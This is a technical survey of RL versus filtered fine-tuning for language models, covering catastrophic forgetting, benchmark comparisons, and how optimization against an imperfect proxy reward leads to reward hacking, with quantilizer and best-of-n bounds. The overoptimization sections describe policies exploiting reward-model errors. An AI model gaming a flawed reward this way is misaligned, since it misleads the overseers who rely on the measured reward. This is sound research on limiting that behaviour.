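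"RL's Razor" compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and on a 7-billion-parameter robot model, trained to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a policy gradient with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. The supervised runs used the same prompts, with answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science. To keep the comparison from depending on one choice of training settings, the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new task and unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial forgetting, most sharply in mathematics.

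To find out what predicts forgetting, they built a small task on which they could train a network to convergence hundreds of times. The network had to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so many different policies were perfect. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy at classifying clothes. D(reference || policy), measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. D(policy || reference) explained 93%, and measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, D(reference || policy) explained 71%.

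Two further experiments suggest that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm. A model trained with supervised learning on labels from the closest perfectly accurate distribution forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off.

The most relevant test for filtering methods compared four objectives on the science questions. Fine-tuning only on the current model's correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also used wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from training on the current model's samples, not from negative examples, so a filtering method that does the same can get it too.

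A strict filter makes the smallest change that guarantees acceptance. Building on this, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that alternating between filtering and a forward-KL fit converges to the policy that minimizes D(policy || reference) among representable policies with perfect reward. The theorem assumes 0/1 rewards and a family of policies with a convenient geometry, which they acknowledge neural networks generally lack. It also doesn't cover their best predictor, which is the divergence in the other direction, D(reference || policy).

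A more serious gap is that the proof requires every fit to be complete, or the fitting errors to have a finite sum, whereas a policy gradient takes one small step and samples again. In the running example, suppose a verifier accepts only B and C, and the policy has one logit per response. Complete fits keep the probabilities of B and C at two to one and end 0.80 nats from the starting model. Exact REINFORCE steps favor whichever correct response is already more common. When 99% of samples pass, B has 94% of the probability and C has 5%, and the policy is 0.98 nats from the starting model, while the closest policy with that success rate is 0.74 nats away. Experiments support a bias toward nearby solutions, but this example shows that it is not a general property of policy gradients.

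### Later tests and objections

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also compares frozen and fresh samples from the model itself, which matters for filtering. In the table, "Self-SFT" trains for two epochs on the initial model's own correct answers, and "SFT" uses answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The target task was MMLU, a test of general knowledge. "Drop" is the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, and KL is D(reference || policy).

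| Method | Llama 1B: drop | KL | Qwen 1.5B: drop | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-SFT | 34.6 | 39.3 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| SFT | 28.9 | 48.4 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Training on a fixed set of the model's own samples protected it from forgetting no better than training on another model's answers. But when new samples were generated at the start of each epoch, the model forgot little or nothing, and its accuracy on the target task was at least comparable to ordinary SFT. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

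This is consistent with the arithmetic of compounding, because a fixed 0/1 filter has the same exact target whether the samples are frozen or fresh. The difference comes from how the model fits the samples. Once every fresh sample passes the filter, the average gradient is zero, so training stops moving the model in any consistent direction. On frozen samples, the loss keeps falling as the model memorizes those texts. With graded rewards, the effect of training on fresh samples does compound, but neither study tested that case.

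Chen and colleagues also question how well KL predicts forgetting. Self-SFT moved both models less than SFT did, yet caused more forgetting. Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. But they estimated KL from 100 examples and pooled tasks on which it ranged from below 1 to above 1,000, so the relationship could still be stronger within each task.

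Piskorz and colleagues pose the strongest challenge to the role of fresh samples. They trained small student models to imitate larger teachers, independently varying which model wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence, and the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model had written the text. When they swept the learning rate on an arithmetic task, training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's own in nearly every comparison.

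These results show that on-policy sampling alone does not prevent forgetting. They don't directly test the claim about nearby solutions, because imitation trains the student to match a particular teacher wherever the samples come from, while a verifier accepts any correct answer. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives a compatible result by assuming that KL determines forgetting: on-policy self-distillation causes extra forgetting when the teacher's distribution changes the original model's relative probabilities among correct answers or among wrong ones. But learning rate is a plausible confounder in comparisons of supervised and reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate also reduced Self-SFT's forgetting, although Self-SFT then failed to reach the same accuracy on the target task.

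Another objection concerns where to measure the distance. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports two models whose outputs had drifted almost equally far, by a different measure from KL, but which retained 83% and 95% of their earlier performance. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting that uses the KL divergence on the old task, and *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a similar bound for small updates. Shenfeld and colleagues measure the distance on the new task because a model's old tasks are too numerous to list, but this is only a proxy for the distance on the old tasks. A developer who knows which abilities the model must keep can measure the KL divergence on prompts that exercise them.

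## Measured accuracy: what failed samples and fresh samples add

When a verifier is nearly always right, experimenters can compare filtering with policy gradients by training models with each method on the same problems and measuring test accuracy. Some comparisons find almost no gap, while one finds a gap of about ten percentage points. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how experimenters ran the filter and whether the method they called filtering also trained on failed samples.

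### The case that GRPO is close to filtered fine-tuning

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, they sampled four responses from the current model to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT fine-tuned on the correct responses alone. RAFT++ also used only correct responses but added PPO's probability ratio and clipping. "Reinforce" used rewards of +1 and −1 with no baseline, and Reinforce-Rej did the same but skipped problems on which all four responses were right or all four were wrong. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

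| Method | Learns from failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | In mixed groups | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | In mixed groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Plain RAFT trailed GRPO by 4.0 and 2.5 points, while RAFT++ trailed it by only 0.2 and 0.8. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations, once its entropy had dropped, and GRPO overtook it. However, RAFT++ is only loosely a form of fine-tuning, because the probability ratio in its loss makes it essentially a clipped policy gradient for a 0/1 reward with no baseline.

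Xiong and colleagues also examined why GRPO outperforms Reinforce. Skipping problems whose sampled answers were all wrong helped Reinforce most, while dividing by the standard deviation added little, so they attribute GRPO's advantage to its implicit filtering of these problems. Subtracting each problem's mean reward also gives all-wrong groups zero weight, yet that change alone did not improve the reward, which fits poorly with their explanation.

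Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim, in *RL in Name Only?*, that GRPO reduces to repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples, because the reward comes only at the end of a response and GRPO gives every token equal credit. They tested three versions of this fine-tuning on GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. One version raised the probability of successes, one lowered that of failures, and one did both, all using samples from the current model.

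| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Successes only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Failures only | 55.3% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |
| Both | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

The version that trains on both successes and failures stays within two points of GRPO in three of the four columns, and within 1.3 points on GSM8K for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Raising the probability of successes and lowering that of failures with equal weight on fresh samples is REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1. The match therefore shows that GRPO's particular weights add little to a simpler policy gradient, but not that a model can do without failures. The successes-only version, which is what "filtering" usually means, trailed GRPO on GSM8K by 2.6 to 4.7 points on all four smaller models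 tested. On Countdown, it ranged from 6 points ahead of GRPO to 18 points behind.

### A controlled comparison with a frozen filter

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares GRPO with rejection sampling fine-tuning, using the same prompts and verifier for both. In each synthetic problem, the model applies a few filters and transformations to a given range of integers, then computes one number from the result, such as the median. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

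Chaudhry sorted problems by how often the base model solved them in eight attempts and built three training sets. "Easy" has 100 problems that the model solved at least six times. "Mixed" has 100 problems, split about evenly among easy, medium and hard (at most one success). "Curated" keeps the 73 Mixed problems with at least one success and one failure, since these are the ones GRPO could learn from.

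The filtering arm drew 192 responses per prompt from the base model, once, and fine-tuned on the distinct correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps without a KL penalty, and each step sampled eight responses to each of eight prompts from the current model. GRPO had 19,200 samples each on Easy, Mixed and Curated. Filtering had the same number on Easy and Mixed, but 14,016 on Curated. To rule out a badly tuned baseline, Chaudhry chose the filter's learning rate and number of epochs from a sweep of 27 runs, while GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work. The table shows accuracy on 300 test problems, averaged over three seeds.

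| Training prompts | Filtering | GRPO | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 | 4.8 to 12.1 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 | 4.8 to 13.7 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 6.7 to 15.1 |

The untrained model scored 67.3%, so filtering barely changed accuracy and the gap is roughly GRPO's whole improvement. Most of that improvement came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the base model scored 29%, the filtered models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. A single GRPO run with a random reward scored 47.7%, and one with a reward for format alone scored 63.7%, so the gain depended on rewarding correct answers.

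These scores use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. With ordinary sampling, filtering did help, raising accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but GRPO reached 70% to 77%. Training with the format-only reward reached 60%, so better formatting could explain the filter's gain.

GRPO made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98.0% of them at least once and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%, a difference within sampling error.

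The filter scored 2.7 points lower on Curated than on Mixed, although Chaudhry had predicted before training that curating the prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Choosing prompts of intermediate difficulty is therefore not enough to explain GRPO's lead. Resampling helped more, with three rounds of filtering, each on samples from the latest model, reaching 70.1% on Curated and recovering 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. That share is rough, because the repeated version also took more gradient steps, and evaluating the same model on a different machine could move its score by up to 2.3 points.

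The experiment covers one synthetic task and one base model, with at most 100 training prompts. Chaudhry added the Easy and Mixed comparisons and the repeated filtering after seeing test results. The token limit also complicates the comparison, because responses that reached 4,352 tokens counted as wrong and GRPO models wrote longer responses. Even if every truncated response from the filtered models were right and every one from the GRPO models wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a set of harder problems, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's responses, too many for a fair comparison.

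These results are compatible with the much smaller gaps that Xiong and colleagues found. Their filtering methods drew new samples at every iteration from a huge pool of problems, while Chaudhry's main filtering method trained for several epochs on samples drawn once from a small set. Chaudhry's gap combines the effects of failed samples, fresh samples and the weight on hard prompts, so we need other experiments to separate them.

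### Pushing probability away from failures

On fresh samples with a 0/1 reward, dropping the failures doesn't change a policy gradient's average update, because the baseline doesn't affect that average. A baseline of 0 gives failures zero weight, so the method trains only on successes, while a baseline of 1 gives successes zero weight, so it trains only on failures. Both methods follow the gradient of the success rate p on average, as does any mixture of the two.

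The baseline does affect the noise. The average squared weight is a rough measure of it.

| Samples used | Baseline | Noise at p = 0.1 | Noise at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Failures only | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Both, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both, weighted around the mean reward | p | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Successes alone give a fairly clean signal on hard prompts and a noisy one on easy prompts, and failures alone do the reverse. This may also be why all-wrong groups hurt Xiong and colleagues' Reinforce. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, 81% of groups of four contain only failures. Those groups push the model in the right direction and contribute 43% of the average update, but they also contribute about 81% of the noise.

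In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of failed samples by training on either only the correct or only the incorrect samples from the current model. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set.

| Samples used | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
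| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training on failures alone nearly matched GRPO when the model had a single attempt. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-4B scored 94.0% on MATH after training on failures alone and 93.9% after GRPO, while training on successes alone brought no improvement. Training on successes alone scored highest at one attempt on two small competition sets, but by less than two points.

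Zhu and colleagues explain this token by token. Raising the probability of a correct token takes probability from every alternative, including other correct ones. Lowering the probability of a wrong token redistributes it among the alternatives, and the more likely ones gain more. This accurately describes single updates, but it can't be the whole explanation. Their two objectives are p and −(1 − p), which differ only by a constant, so the average gradients on fresh samples are identical. The measured differences must come from noise, from taking several steps on each batch, or from details such as clipping.

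The noise matters most once the model has solved a prompt. In the running example, suppose a verifier accepts only B and C, and the policy already gives B with probability 0.67 and C with probability 0.33. Training on failures then stops, because there are none. Training on successes continues, and although its average update is zero, each sample still moves the policy in a random direction. With one logit per response and a learning rate of 1, a single sample of B raises B's probability to 0.80, and a single sample of C lowers it to 0.35. Nothing corrects these random changes, so over many steps the policy tends to drift toward giving one answer almost always. GRPO avoids this drift because when all responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero.

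In Samineni and colleagues' experiments, training on failed samples alone worked on GSM8K but scored zero on Countdown. The smaller model started below 0.1% on both tasks, so a low initial score doesn't explain the difference by itself. A plausible explanation is that on GSM8K the model could already solve many problems but answered in the wrong format, which penalizing failures was enough to correct. On Countdown, it may have needed to find solutions it rarely produced.

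On frozen samples, the equivalence between successes and failures breaks down after the first step, and failures can change the average update. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* tests this case by training Llama 3 8B on one fixed set of its own responses, with and without the failures. Naive REINFORCE, whose loss has no lower bound on frozen failures, improved at first and then collapsed. The proposed method trains on successes as ordinary fine-tuning does, but multiplies each failure's weight by

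min( policy(y)/reference(y), 1 ).

A failure that has become a tenth as likely as it was counts a tenth as much. With this correction, training on all the samples was stable and clearly beat training on the successes alone. Much of the benefit came from questions that the model had rarely or never answered correctly. Accuracy was highest when successes made up an effective 10% to 20% of the data, whether their actual share was 10% or 50%. Because the runs with and without failures used the same fixed set of samples, comparing them gives the clearest evidence that failures themselves carry useful information for a method like Chaudhry's single-round filter.

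### Sampling from the current model

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* distinguished the use of failed samples from the use of fresh ones in 2024, before these comparisons. It classified methods by whether they sample from the current policy and whether they have a "negative gradient" that lowers the probability of some responses. PPO has both properties, DPO on a fixed dataset has only the negative gradient, and repeated filtering has only the current-policy sampling.

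To isolate the effect of freshness, the paper kept the algorithm fixed and varied how many samples it drew before refreshing them. Fresher samples made PPO learn faster and reach a higher true reward in a task where the reward favored the shortest possible response, which the reference model rarely gave. Fresher samples made little difference in another task, where the best response had about average length. When samples were reused, PPO tolerated eight updates per sample, while fine-tuning on best-of-n winners improved with two but got worse with many more.

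The paper kept the data fixed and varied the loss to isolate the effect of the negative gradient. DPO beat fine-tuning on the preferred responses when good responses were rare under the reference model, and roughly matched it when they were common. Combining DPO's negative gradient with fresh samples worked better than using either alone. However, when the two responses in a pair were similar, the negative gradient sometimes made both less likely and moved probability to responses outside the data, which might be good or bad.

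Hard problems with a verifier resemble the short-response task, because the model rarely samples the responses that earn reward. In Chaudhry's Mixed set, 192 attempts per prompt produced no correct answer to five of the 100 prompts, so a frozen filter can never learn from those five directly. A model that keeps sampling may start to solve them as it improves on related problems. Chaudhry's repeated filter tests this only partially, because it refreshed its samples three times, while GRPO did so 300 times. Xiong and colleagues' filters refreshed their samples every iteration and came much closer to GRPO's accuracy, but they also had far more problems to train on.

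Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, question the value of fresh samples on theoretical grounds. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and optimization is exact, learning a reward from preferences and then running RL gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the preferences directly. Sampling adds no information to what the preferences contain. They think RL does better in practice because judging an answer is often simpler than producing one, so learning a reward model first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple reward models. Their main setting is a reward learned from a fixed dataset. Their objection has less force for the comparisons here, where a program adds information by checking each new answer.

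### The weight on hard prompts

Chaudhry's filter pooled its accepted responses, so easy prompts dominated the training data. Hard prompts made up 34% of the Mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted responses, or 7%. GRPO sampled all prompts equally often and gave rare successes extra weight. Since most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, this difference in weighting may explain part of the gap. Curation didn't test this, because it removed prompts without equalizing the number of responses per remaining prompt.

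Changing only the prompt weights improved results in the MaxRL experiments, which come closest to isolating the effect of those weights. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* reports a related gain from keeping only the first correct response among 64 per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with random failures. After several rounds on GSM8K, this method reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It equalized the successes across problems but also raised the share of failures, so the result doesn't show which change helped. Chaudhry suggests limiting accepted responses per prompt, which would test the effect of prompt weights in a filter that still ignores failures.

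## Overoptimization of an imperfect reward

Those experiments used verifiers that rarely make mistakes. When the reward is less reliable, a method that raises it efficiently may also exploit its errors efficiently. The damage from an error depends on how far the method can raise the probability of a response that the reward overrates.

### How much more likely a bad response can become

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in a million samples, and a flaw in the proxy gives that response a very high score. Best-of-n can make it at most n times as likely, because each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. A filter makes every accepted response 1/a times as likely, where a is the acceptance rate. Neither factor depends on how high the score is. With one round of raw-reward weighting, the factor grows in proportion to the score. With the tilted distribution,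 it grows exponentially with the score until the response has most of the probability.

The table assumes that the other responses all score close to 1.

| Method | Harmful response scores 11 | Harmful response scores 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that accepts half | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |
| Best-of-4 | at most 4 in a million | at most 4 in a million |
| Raw reward, one round | 11 in a million | 21 in a million |
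| Tilted, β = 1 | 2% | 99.8% |

If the proxy overrates one response by e points, that response's odds under the tilted distribution are exp(e/β) times what they would be with the correct score. In the running example, the proxy overrates D by 3 points, which multiplies D's odds by 20 at β = 1 and by 403 at β = 0.5.

A limit on growth also limits expected harm. Let harm(y) be any non-negative measure of harm, and let R be the largest value of policy(y)/reference(y). Then

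E_policy[harm] = Σ reference(y) · (policy(y)/reference(y)) · harm(y) ≤ R · E_reference[harm].

Best-of-4 therefore causes at most four times the expected harm of a single sample from the reference model, however wrong the reward is. This bound holds even if nobody knows which responses are harmful. For a filter, the bound applies to the target distribution, so a model that fits the target badly can exceed it. Removing duplicates from the accepted samples can also break the bound. In the running example, deduplication raises D from 0.05 to one third, a factor of 6.7, although the filter's limit is 2.

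A KL budget gives a much weaker guarantee. A policy within 0.64 nats of the reference model (the usual formula's value for best-of-4) could give the one-in-a-million response 6% of the time. KL divergence averages the log-ratio over all responses, so a policy can use the whole budget to raise the probability of one response.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a decision rule called a quantilizer around this kind of limit. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. With the reference model as the base, these quantilizers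 are the same as filters that keep the top 10% and 1% of responses.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same cost guarantee. If no response may become more than 10 times as likely as under the reference distribution, a strategy gets the most proxy reward by raising the best response to its limit, then the next best, until the probabilities sum to one. This leaves only the top 10% of the reference distribution by proxy reward.

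Best-of-10 has the same limit of 10, but with continuous rewards its average response is at the 91st percentile, compared with the 95th for a 0.1-quantilizer. Best-of-n needs 19 samples to reach the 95th percentile, which raises its limit to 19. However, best-of-10 stays closer to the reference model in KL divergence, at 1.40 nats compared with 2.30 for the quantilizer. Which rule is safer therefore depends on whether the main concern is a rare disaster or a broad change in behavior.

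The guarantee can still allow a lot of damage. In the running example, a 0.1-quantilizer raises D from 0.05 to 0.50, the full factor of 10 that the guarantee allows, and its mean true reward is 0. MIRI also notes that the rule depends strongly on the base distribution and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. When an agent makes a series of choices, the limits for each choice multiply. If it selects each of ten steps by best-of-4, a harmful ten-step sequence can become 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. The limits also multiply over repeated rounds of best-of-n distillation.

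### True reward at different strengths

The running example puts these limits next to the true reward.

| Setting | Probability of A | Probability of D | KL distance | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, proxy at least 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Raw reward, one round | 0 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.57 |
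| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 1.34 | 1.56 | −0.12 |

The mean true reward here is 1 − P(A) − 2 · P(D). Raw-reward weighting, best-of-4 and the tilted distribution give the exploit, D, nearly the same probability, so they differ mostly in how much they reduce the probability of the useless response, A. These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the settings optimize with different strengths. Best-of-16, for example, is the same method as best-of-4 with more samples, but its mean true reward is lower than the untrained model's.

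Tuning each method for true reward makes the comparison fairer. Best-of-n then peaks at 0.59 with n = 3, and the tilted distribution peaks at 0.44 with β = 1.8. The filter still scores highest, at 0.80, but only because its threshold happens to be well placed.

As 1/β increases, the mean true reward of the tilted distribution changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under that distribution. The mean true reward therefore peaks, and overoptimization begins, when the correlation between the two rewards turns from positive to negative among the policy's own samples. In the running example, the correlation is 0.38 under the reference model and reaches zero at β = 1.8. A good correlation on the reference model's samples is little help in predicting where the sign will change.

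For best-of-n, the expected true reward changes with n at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and log F, where F is the response's quantile under the reference model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this derivative to find the conditions for a turning point, and shows that they also hold when true reward is plotted against KL distance instead of n. It distinguishes "reward hacking", in which true reward rises before it falls, from "reward grokking", in which it falls before it rises. An early decline therefore doesn't prove that stronger optimization would lower true reward further, though relying on a recovery would be risky.

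### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues measured these curves for language models in 2022. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO (mostly without a KL penalty).

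With d as the square root of the KL distance, and the gold score starting from zero, two formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − κ · d)

PPO: gold score = d · (α − κ · log d).

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and κ the damage from overoptimization, and their values depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2κ) and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL distance. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(α/κ − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance. The PPO formula can't hold close to the starting point, because its slope there would be infinite.

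Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well in a later experiment up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

PPO used far more KL distance than best-of-n to reach the same gain and the same amount of overoptimization. Best-of-n's KL distance grows only with log n, while unpenalized PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Plotting gold score against proxy score makes the two methods look much more alike. PPO began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher gold peak, so the experiment doesn't show that best-of-n is safer.

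In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance, as the theory of the tilted distribution predicts. But the gold score depended only on the distance, so the additional proxy reward was all error. Penalized runs settled at a smaller distance, which affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

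A better proxy helped more. Larger reward models had smaller values of κ, and more comparisons improved the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed only slightly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training for four epochs instead of one on the same comparisons did not help. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL distance.

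Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed, a gain of one point in proxy reward brings an average true gain of

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed error. If the two have equal variance, selecting responses with a high proxy reward raises the true reward by half as much as the proxy, on average. Error of this kind makes the true reward grow more slowly than the proxy but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall seen in experiments mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

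### How far a given amount of preference data can take a model

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) ).

Their model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. They prove that

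gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The part with K is the square-root limit that applies to any policy. The other part follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives only an average reward. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant responses in the data, and the maximum of m normal variables exceeds their mean by at most σ · √(2 log m). Comparing every pair within a small set of responses achieves the same growth rate, with a smaller constant.

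Collecting more data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. The law also implies that the KL budget should be close to log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and there is no gain from exceeding that value.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model for each of 128 test prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n or tilting reached at any strength. The table shows R², the share of variance each curve explains, for the smallest proxy. The noisy labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them.

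| Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Clean | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |

The law fits best-of-n and tilting almost equally well, so the amount of data seems to matter more than the choice between the two methods. The results clearly rule out growth with M or √M. They barely distinguish √log M from log M for this proxy, although the difference is statistically significant for the larger proxies.

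These fits test only how peak reward depends on M, not the recommended KL budget. "Tilting" means reweighting the 8,192 samples by exp(reward/β), so no policy was trained. A trained policy can produce responses that are absent from such a pool.

The theory also explains a plateau rather than a decline. The proxy in the proof assigns each response its average true reward given the data, so any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward, and overoptimization can't occur. Real reward models lack this property because they extrapolate confidently to responses that the data provide little information about.

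### Why best-of-n gets worse with more samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove limits on the damage from a given reward error. They measure the error by ε², the average squared difference between proxy and true reward on the reference model's samples. Their measure of performance is regret, the amount by which the true reward falls short of that of a good comparison policy. They also define coverage,

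C = E_comparison[ comparison(y) / reference(y) ],

which is small when the reference model often gives the comparison policy's responses. If the comparison policy is the reference model restricted to correct answers, C is one over the success rate.

No algorithm can guarantee a regret below about √C · ε. For best-of-n, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

C/n + √n · ε,

where the maximum reward is 1. The C/n term is the risk of drawing no good response, and it shrinks with n. The √n · ε term comes from the limit on growth. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under best-of-n is at most ε times the square root of E_reference[(best-of-n/reference)²]. That expectation equals the average of best-of-n/reference under best-of-n itself, which cannot exceed n.

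A small average error in the proxy can ruin the output of best-of-n when n is large. Suppose the proxy scores every response correctly except one worthless response, which has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and gets the maximum score of 1. Then ε is 0.01. Best-of-100 returns the worthless response 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

The best n is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), which balances the two terms and gives regret that scales with ε^(2/3) instead of ε. Huang and colleagues construct worst-case problems on which best-of-n cannot improve on this scaling for any n. But when the largest ratio of the comparison policy's probability to the reference model's is about as small as C, a well-chosen n is close to optimal. This happens when the true reward is 0 or 1 and the comparison policy is the reference model restricted to correct answers.

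Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with half the chi-squared divergence. The optimal policy is

reference(y) · max( 0, (reward(y) − λ)/β ),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. If no response drops to zero, the multiplier is simply 1 + advantage/β, where the advantage is the proxy reward minus its mean. An error in the reward thus adds to the multiplier instead of multiplying it exponentially. When β equals the mean reward, λ is zero and this policy is exactly one round of raw-reward weighting, so the old method has a pessimistic interpretation that its inventors didn't give it.

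| β | D, KL penalty | D, chi-squared penalty | True reward, KL penalty | True reward, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.55 | −1.00 | −0.10 |

The same β doesn't mean the same strength under the two penalties, but they do treat extreme scores differently. If D scored 10 instead of 2, its probability at β = 1 would be 0.50 under the chi-squared penalty and 0.998 under the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty doesn't always prevent overoptimization either, since at β = 0.05 or below the policy produces only D.

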